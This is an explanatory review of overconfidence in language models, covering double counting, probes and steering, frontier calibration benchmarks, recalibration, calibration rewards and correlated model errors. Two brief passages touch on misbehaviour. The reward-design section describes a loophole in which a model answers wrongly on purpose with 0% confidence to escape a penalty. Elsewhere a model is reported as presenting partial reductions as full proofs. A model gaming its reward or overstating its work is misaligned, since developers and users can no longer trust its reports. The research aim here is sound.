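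Neither label changes the question or the answer, so a model that only double counted the evidence in them would give the same confidence under both labels. But the label itself could lead to a kind of double counting. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts an answer because the answer appears to be its own. Suppose a model considers an answer 70% likely to be right, and that on questions with four options it chooses the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If the model treats its choice as separate evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7, its confidence rises to 94%. But the choice came from the same knowledge as the 70%, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1.

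The experiment doesn't show whether models treat having written an answer as evidence that it is right, or have simply learned to stand by what they say. If they treat it as evidence, the extra confidence should be larger on subjects where the model is usually right. Researchers could test this by telling a model how accurate its past answers were.

### Two confidences for the same answer

If a model gave too much weight to the evidence for an answer, both its token probability and its stated confidence should be too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), an audit of small open-weight models published in May 2026, the two often differed widely. The largest differences were on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question:

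| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. For Llama and Mistral, token probabilities were fairly close to accuracy, so most of the error must have arisen between choosing the answer and stating a confidence in it. Gemma's token probabilities were already far from its accuracy, so other causes may have contributed to its error.

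On four easier tests, ECE was usually about the same for the two measures or lower for stated confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee found the strongest overconfidence where accuracy was low and the token probabilities were spread over several options. The models' stated confidence seems to be high almost regardless of the question, which causes little calibration error when most answers are right.

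Some of these figures depend on how the researchers calculated token probabilities. They used each valid option's share of the total probability given to valid options, and using the raw probabilities instead changed ECE by an average of 0.149. The overconfidence in stated numbers was more robust and remained for all five models when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

### Confidence signals inside the model

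Two studies from 2026 looked inside models for the source of their stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each model's wrong answers in the prompt with the right ones and kept the cases where this sharply reduced the model's tendency to state a high number.

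They then traced most of the difference to a small group of the model's components, mainly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the other two sets. Removing the most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

To test whether these components cause overconfidence more generally, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the top ten while the model was stating its confidence, a technique called steering. They subtracted part of the average difference between the components' outputs for the wrong answers and for the substituted right answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. On MMLU, the best settings reduced ECE by only about 33% for Qwen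 and 57% for Llama.

Steering mostly lowered reported confidence without making it more informative. Llama's Brier score on PopQA fell by 0.334, from 0.495 to 0.161. Its ECE before steering was 0.570, which implies a miscalibration term of at least 0.570², or 0.325, so removing the overall excess confidence explains nearly all of the improvement. The components therefore behave like a fixed upward bias, whereas the excess in naive Bayes depends on how many overlapping features support the answer. However, the study did not vary the amount of evidence. It also did not examine base models, so it can't show whether post-training created the bias.

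In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked whether models contain better information about their accuracy than they report. They trained a probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations before it began its answer, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

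The probes for accuracy and stated confidence had almost unrelated weights, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Changing the activations in the direction that raises predicted accuracy would therefore leave predicted stated confidence almost unchanged. With a different method of finding the two directions, the similarity depended on the prompt. It reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the same prompt also asked for a solution.

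Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number. For each question, they steered the model toward the confidence that the probe recommended. The table shows ECE on a set of mathematics problems:

| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

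The improvement shows that the activations contain useful information about accuracy and that steering can make the stated number reflect that information. It does not show that the model could use the information unaided, because the probe learned from questions with known answers. Reporting the probe's estimate directly might work equally well.

The first column fits poorly with the view that token probabilities are sound and only the stated confidences are wrong, because the token probabilities there were much worse. A likely reason is that these problems need several steps, and written reasoning makes the final answer probable as the next token even when it is wrong. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration only where a model can tell in advance what its answer will be.

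Steering with directions found in the base models also worked in their post-trained versions. One of these directions reduced the post-trained Llama's average stated confidence from 88% to 39%. The mechanism that sets stated confidence evidently survived post-training, which suggests that post-training changed how the model uses it.

### What comparisons with fixed evidence can rule out

If confidence changes while the question, the answer and the documents stay the same, double counting that evidence cannot explain all of the error in confidence. It may still explain some of it, because comparing the two conditions shows only the part of the error that differs between them.

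Suppose a model reads two copies of a report that justifies a confidence of 80%. The base model treats the copies as independent evidence and reaches 94%. Post-training then multiplies the log odds by 1.5, and the assistant reports 98.5%. A researcher who compares the base model with the assistant will find only the increase from 94% to 98.5%, because the larger error, from 80% to 94%, is present in both.

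Base models' good calibration limits how large such a shared error can be, but only for questions like the tested ones, which mostly came without documents. A base model could be calibrated on trivia and still double count reprinted news stories. Post-training could also make a model count copies more heavily than before. The effect of post-training would then involve double counting, even with the same prompt.

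An experiment that varies both factors could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give a base model and its post-trained version the same questions with one report, two copies of it or two independent reports:

| Cause of overconfidence | Effect of adding a copy, base model | Effect of adding a copy, post-trained model | Post-trained model with one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double counting learned in pretraining | Confidence rises | Confidence rises equally | Same as base model |
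| Double counting learned in post-training | No change | Confidence rises | Same as base model |
| General exaggeration from post-training | No change | No change | More confident than base model |

The causes could also occur together. The experiments in earlier sections show that some post-trained models give too much weight to repeated reports, but because they included no base models, they cannot show when the models learned to do this.

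### Frontier models in 2026

Most of these studies used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Tests of frontier models, the most capable ones available, show that severe overconfidence is no longer universal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about calculations, physical puzzles, exact words in famous books and facts that no model could know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Opus was slightly underconfident in all four categories. A human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105.

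Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newest models at the time. Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration.

Later tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 compared stated confidence with accuracy directly:

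| Task | Model | Stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising AI-generated portraits | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 points |
| Recognising AI-generated portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 points |
| Answering research questions, where stated confidence was at least 90% | GPT-5.6 Sol | +15.6 points |
| Solving open mathematical conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | +51.4 points |

The portrait figures come from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (August 2026). Most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points, but those added in July were much closer to calibrated.

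*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested models as question-answering agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers had an average confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%. When the relevant evidence was harder to find, the figures were almost the same, at 98.4% and 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 reported a wider range of confidence levels.

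The largest gap comes from a November study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13, mainly because they were already solved or badly stated. Over about three weeks, the model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, while its average forecast was 61.7%:

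| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model had to predict whether it would find a proof, which is harder than rating a finished answer. The selection of problems probably widened the gap too. A model that searches a large field for conjectures it can solve will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem to a simpler one as a full proof.

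GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly calibrated on portraits but overconfident by more than 15 points on research questions. Post-training alone can't explain the difference, since the same model took both tests. As in the audit of small models, part of the reason may be that stated confidence varies less than accuracy from one task to another. The forecasts for the conjectures were still informative. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, a success rate of 24%, and five of the rest, a success rate of 7%.

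## How to correct and combine reported probabilities

GPT-5.6 Sol's error differs from task to task, so no single correction would make it calibrated. Subtracting 15 points from its stated confidence would roughly repair its answers to research questions but make its judgements of portraits 15 points too low. The best repair depends on the cause:

| Cause of the error | Repair | What the repair needs |
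|---|---|---|
| Log odds too large throughout one kind of task | Recalibration | Cases of that kind with known outcomes |
| Training that never compares stated confidence with the truth | Training that rewards calibrated confidence | Access to the model, and questions with known answers |
| Extra confidence in answers labelled as the model's own | A prompt that presents the answer as the user's | Control of the prompt |
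| Copied reports counted as independent | Weights that allow for shared sources | A record of where each report came from |
| Overlapping opinions counted in full by a person or program | Weights that allow for shared errors | Past cases that show how often the opinions are wrong together |

### Recalibrating naive Bayes

Recalibration replaces each reported probability with a frequency estimated from past cases. Platt scaling and isotonic regression do this by fitting a curve. Binning is simpler, and it improved naive Bayes in a study of charity mailings.

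*Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) uses records of a charity's past donors. Each new letter cost $0.68, so writing to someone was worthwhile if the probability of a donation times its expected size exceeded $0.68. The threshold probability is 6.8% for a person who would give $10 and 3.4% for one who would give $20. Because the threshold varies from person to person, the charity needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

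About 5% of the people donated. Naive Bayes ranked them well, but its scores were too extreme, which Zadrozny and Elkan attribute to positive correlations between features. To correct the scores, they sorted the 95,412 training cases by score and cut the list into ten bins of equal size. A new person then received the share of donors in the bin that matched their score. The table shows the results for 96,367 other people:

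| Probabilities | Brier score | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.0506 | $9,531 |
| Naive Bayes after binning | 0.0476 | $14,642 |
| The base rate for everyone | 0.0480 | $12,252 |

(The published errors are twice as large because they add up both classes, as Brier's original score did.) Giving everyone a probability of 100%, which sends a letter to practically everyone, earned $10,560. The charity would have earned less with uncorrected naive Bayes than with a mass mailing, even though the classifier had useful information about who would donate. Binning raised the profit by 54% without any new information about the people.

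Binning also discards the ranking within each bin, because every case in a bin gets the same probability. More bins would preserve more of the ranking, but each would contain fewer cases, so its frequency would be less reliable.

Platt scaling has a different weakness. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, explain that it suits scores with a normal distribution in each class, whereas the scores of naive Bayes are often heavily skewed. Platt scaling can then make the probabilities worse than they were. It can even spoil a calibrated classifier, because no choice of its two parameters leaves every probability unchanged. Beta calibration uses three parameters, a, b and c, to correct an original probability s:

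corrected log odds = a × log s − b × log(1 − s) + c

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the formula leaves the probability unchanged. With a = b = 0.5 and c = 0, it halves the log odds, which exactly corrects for the clerk entering the clinic's test result twice. If a and b differ, the formula can correct probabilities near 0 differently from those near 1. In experiments, Kull and colleagues found that beta calibration worked better than Platt scaling for naive Bayes.

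*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* applies it to three medical data sets. The study measures overconfidence by the calibration slope, the multiplier that makes the reported log odds best fit the outcomes. A slope of 0.5 means the log odds were about twice as large as they should have been.

| Data set | Features | Slope, naive Bayes | Slope after beta calibration | Brier score, naive Bayes | Brier score after beta calibration |
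|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.182 | 0.172 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.117 | 0.108 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.051 | 0.043 |

The breast cancer data had the most features and by far the most inflated log odds, which were about six times too large. Many of those features overlap. For example, radius, perimeter and area all measure size. Three data sets are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern is what we would expect from double counting.

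All these methods need labelled cases, and a correction learned on one task may not suit another. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a second language model to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The second model's ECE was 0.07 on new questions like those it was trained on, but averaged 0.24 on six other sets of questions.

### When 94% can mean two different things

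Recalibration also has a limit that more labelled cases cannot remove. The program described earlier reports 94% whenever two sources, each right 80% of the time, support a claim. That figure is correct if the sources are independent, but the true rate is 80% if one copied the other.

Now suppose the program makes 1,000 of these reports, half of each kind. Of the 500 claims with independent sources, about 471 are true, and of the 500 with a copied source, 400 are. In total, 871 claims are true, so any recalibration method will replace 94% with 87%. The new figure is right on average, but it is 7 points too low for the claims with independent sources and 7 points too high for those with a copied source. An editor who publishes only claims with a probability above 90% would now reject all 1,000, including the 500 that qualify.

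The correction also depends on how common copying is. If the share of copied reports rises from 50% to 80%, only 83% of the claims are true, and the recalibrated program is overconfident again.

A better formula would not solve the problem. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule can be right for both kinds of report if it sees only what the reports claim and how reliable each one is. (In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many.) Take two reports that agree, each right with probability p, and an even prior. The correct probability is p if the second report is a copy and p²/[p² + (1 − p)²] if it is independent. The rule receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and the larger of its two errors is at least half the distance between the correct probabilities:

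larger error ≥ p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²])

When p is 0.8, this minimum is 0.07. Multiplying the odds gives 0.94, which suits independent reports, and averaging the two probabilities gives 0.80, which suits copies. The rule can achieve the minimum only by answering 0.87, the midpoint of the two, which is also what recalibration gave in the example. The instruction to count each source once also treats both cases the same way, so it helped with copies and did harm with independent reports.

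The unavoidable error can grow with the number of reports. Ten agreeing reports that are each right 60% of the time justify a probability of 98% if they are independent and 60% if nine are copies of the first. A rule that can't distinguish the two cases must give the same probability in both, so it will be wrong by at least 19 points in one of them.

To do better, the rule needs information about where the reports came from. Bara tested how much this helps in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. In each call, the model estimated a fictional company's revenue from a short memo whose figures were slightly off. A program then combined several estimates into a range that should have had a 95% chance of containing the true revenue:

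| Estimates | Separate memos | Ranges with the true figure, all estimates treated as independent | Ranges with the true figure, shared memos taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 16 | 1 | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| 16 | 16 | 92.7% | 92.7% |

With 32 estimates from one memo, the share in the third column fell to 26.3%. The program that accounted for the shared memo did much better, but its ranges were still too narrow because it treated the errors in each reading as independent. The model tended to repeat its misreadings, and the errors in two readings of the same memo had a correlation of 0.72. Accounting for this correlation as well raised the share to between 94% and 95%. Bara tried this correction only after seeing that the simpler one fell short, but estimated the correlation from separate memos.

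A filter that groups similar texts is a poor substitute for a record of sources. Bara attached stock explanations, worded either alike or differently, to four estimates and had a filter infer how many memos the estimates came from. The filter's count changed by 1.4 on average when the wording changed, but by only 0.04 when the true number of memos went from one to four. The stock explanations contained no trace of the memos, so the experiment shows that such a filter can fail completely, but not how often one would fail on real news articles.

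### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers who can train a model may be able to prevent the error instead of correcting it afterward. The usual reward in reinforcement learning, one point for a right answer, ignores stated confidence. Damani and colleagues added a penalty based on a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score is an example. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

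p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

Used alone, this penalty has a loophole. A model can avoid it entirely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the penalty from the usual point for a right answer. If the model states its true chance of being right, the expected reward is

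p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so the model earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 95% earns 0.43.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit and would again let a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a real attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

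The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed at least one of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model would have good reason to be unsure. The table compares the results with those of other methods:

| Method | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|
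| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, confidence from a probe | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary reward, confidence from a second model | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely changed accuracy on HotpotQA, which was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward. The new prompts also included an instruction for the model to analyse its uncertainty, but that explains little of the improvement in calibration. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

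The improvement was smaller on new tasks, and an ECE of 0.21 is still a large error. The model also continued to assign confidences that added up to more than 100% to contradictory answers.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tried to reduce this remaining error. Their model outputs one confidence in its answer and another in its reasoning. A second penalty grows with the difference between the two when the answer is right, and with the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On tasks unlike the training problems, average ECE fell from 0.20 with the reward of Damani and colleagues to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B.

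With the extra penalty, stating the true probability no longer earns the highest combined reward. If both parts of the reward have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right maximises its reward by stating about 58%. Smaller weights reduce this downward bias but do not eliminate it. Some of the gain may therefore come from lowering confidence in general, which helps only while the model is overconfident.

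Other attempts in 2026 ran into practical problems. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports training a 14-billion-parameter model with this type of reward for 437 steps. Average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%, though the researchers had done little tuning. Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, reduced ECE to 0.031 from the same starting point.

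A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces. A model that almost never states a confidence below 90% has few chances to earn a reward for doing so. This would also explain why, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training on examples of calibrated confidence before applying the reward gave a lower ECE at similar accuracy. Damani and colleagues tried a short warm-up of this kind before training on mathematics. It reduced ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

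According to the theory, calibration need not reduce accuracy, but training does not always reach the best solution. In an experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy peaked after about 400 steps and then fell, while the Brier score continued to improve. On another data set, a small model reported only the confidence levels 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

Even perfect training of this kind would not remove the ambiguity of the 94% report. If the training prompts included both copied and independent sources without showing which were which, a model would earn the highest reward by always saying 87%. It could learn to say 80% for copies and 94% for independent sources only if the prompts distinguished them.

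### Teaching a model how often its samples are right

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) used supervised training to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one response the confidence that would otherwise be estimated from ten. The model first answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers set the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

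The version that Cacioli registered in advance failed. It trained the model only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. Nearly all of these had a target of 95%, and the model learned to report 95% confidence almost every time. The score for how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones fell from 0.554 before training to 0.509 afterward, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

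In a second attempt, which was not part of the plan, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions. The ranking score rose to 0.774 on new questions, while a control model that learned from randomly shuffled targets scored 0.501. But the model now stated only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |

These figures are very close to those of Cole, the overconfident rain forecaster, and can be corrected the same way. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would calibrate the numbers on questions like these. The two levels probably reflect the training data, since the model had answered 85% of the training questions either always or never correctly. Accuracy again fell after training, to 49.7%.

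### Agreement between different models

Someone who combines calibrated reports as if they were independent can still reach an overconfident conclusion. For example, a user might ask two companies' models the same question and take their agreement as strong confirmation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second data set with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

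Models from the same company tended to share more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because two good models would both choose the correct option and be marked wrong. Still, a user can't assume that answers from two leading models are independent just because the models come from different companies.

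Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and each correctly reports a confidence of 80%. If their errors were independent and each wrong option were equally likely, they would both be right on 64% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 1.3%, so 98% of their shared answers would be right. Suppose instead that they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12% of questions rather than 4%, and that they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They are then both right on 72% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 7.2%, so only 91% of their shared answers are right, although each model is as accurate and as well calibrated as before.

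Shared errors also affect automated grading. Developers often use one model to judge others, and Kim and colleagues simulated this by marking an answer correct whenever it matched the judge's own. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, particularly those from the judge's own company, because shared errors counted as correct answers.

The most direct correction is to collect questions with known answers and count how often the models are right when they agree. With more than two models, a developer can use logistic regression to combine their reported log odds, which avoids double counting as long as the overlap between the models stays the same. That overlap could change if, for instance, one company starts training its model on another's output.

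### People who combine an AI's report with their own evidence

A doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis after studying an X-ray might consult an AI system that also reports 80%. If the system relied on the same features of the X-ray, its report adds no new information, and a doctor who treats it as independent evidence will become too confident.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this mistake. A person and an AI each see part of a shared pool of equally informative clues about an unknown quantity, and each averages the clues they see. The person knows how reliable both averages are but treats them as independent, even though some clues are in both.

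Suppose each clue has an error variance of 1, and general experience is worth four clues. A doctor has eight more. The AI has four, and the doctor already knows three of them. Their average squared errors are:

| Estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.125 |
| Doctor alone | 0.083 |
| Doctor with AI, counting its four clues as new | 0.086 |
| Doctor with AI, allowing for the overlap | 0.081 |

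The AI's report contains new information, so a doctor who allowed for the overlap would benefit from it. A doctor who counts every clue as new gives three of them double weight and is slightly less accurate than without the AI. That doctor is also more confident, because they believe the evidence amounts to 16 clues and so expect an error of 1/16, or 0.063.

The result depends on λ, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Amin and colleagues prove that if λ is below one half, the report always helps, even if the person ignores the overlap. If λ is above one half, the report helps only when

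number of AI clues > (2λ − 1) × (number of clues the person has, including experience)

In the example this is 0.5 × 12 = 6, so an AI with the same overlap would need more than six clues to be useful. A weak system that mostly repeats what its user knows can therefore do more harm than a strong one.

Real people may not follow this theory. Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people neglected the correlation between sources, and a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from what the user already has. For example, a system could list the evidence it used and report a likelihood ratio for only the parts the doctor has not seen. The doctor could then multiply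 the odds by that ratio without counting the X-ray twice, provided the new evidence was independent of it.

### Testing a model by repeating its evidence

Users of a commercial model can check it for double counting without training it. They change the prompt in ways that should leave confidence unchanged, then add new evidence that should raise it. Invented claims work best, because the model can't have learned anything about them in training. Users should also specify in the prompt how reliable the reports are. The table assumes an even prior and supporting reports that are each right 80% of the time.

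| Change to a prompt with one report | Correct confidence | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the report, marked as a duplicate | 80% | The model counts copies |
| Add a paraphrase, marked as a restatement | 80% | The model counts different wordings as new evidence |
| Add the report under another outlet's name, marked as a reprint | 80% | The model counts outlets instead of sources |
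| Present the proposed answer as the user's instead of the model's | 80% | The model favours or distrusts its own answers |
| Add a second, independent report | 94% | The model gives new evidence too much or too little weight |

The prompts need the notes that mark the copies, because without them a second article might be an independent report, and some increase in confidence would be reasonable. A further round without the notes would show how the model treats copies it has to recognise itself, but those prompts would have no single correct answer unless they stated how common copying is.

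The change in log odds measures how much weight the model gives to a duplicate report. Suppose its confidence rises from 80% to 90% after a duplicate, an increase of 0.81 in log odds. An independent report should add 1.39, so the duplicate received almost 60% of the weight that an independent report should get. If the same model rises from 80% to 97% after an independent report, it has added 2.09, so it also gives new evidence too much weight. Relative to its own response to new evidence, it gave the duplicate a weight of 39%. Correcting the weight given to duplicates requires better information about sources or a model that uses that information properly, while recalibration may be enough to correct the excess weight given to new evidence.

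Stated confidence can vary between runs, so each version of the prompt needs many runs and many different claims. Answers of 100% need a cap, such as 99.9%, because their log odds are infinite. The last row of the table is as important as the others because a model that used only the first report would pass every test with copies but answer 80% when the correct answer was 94%.
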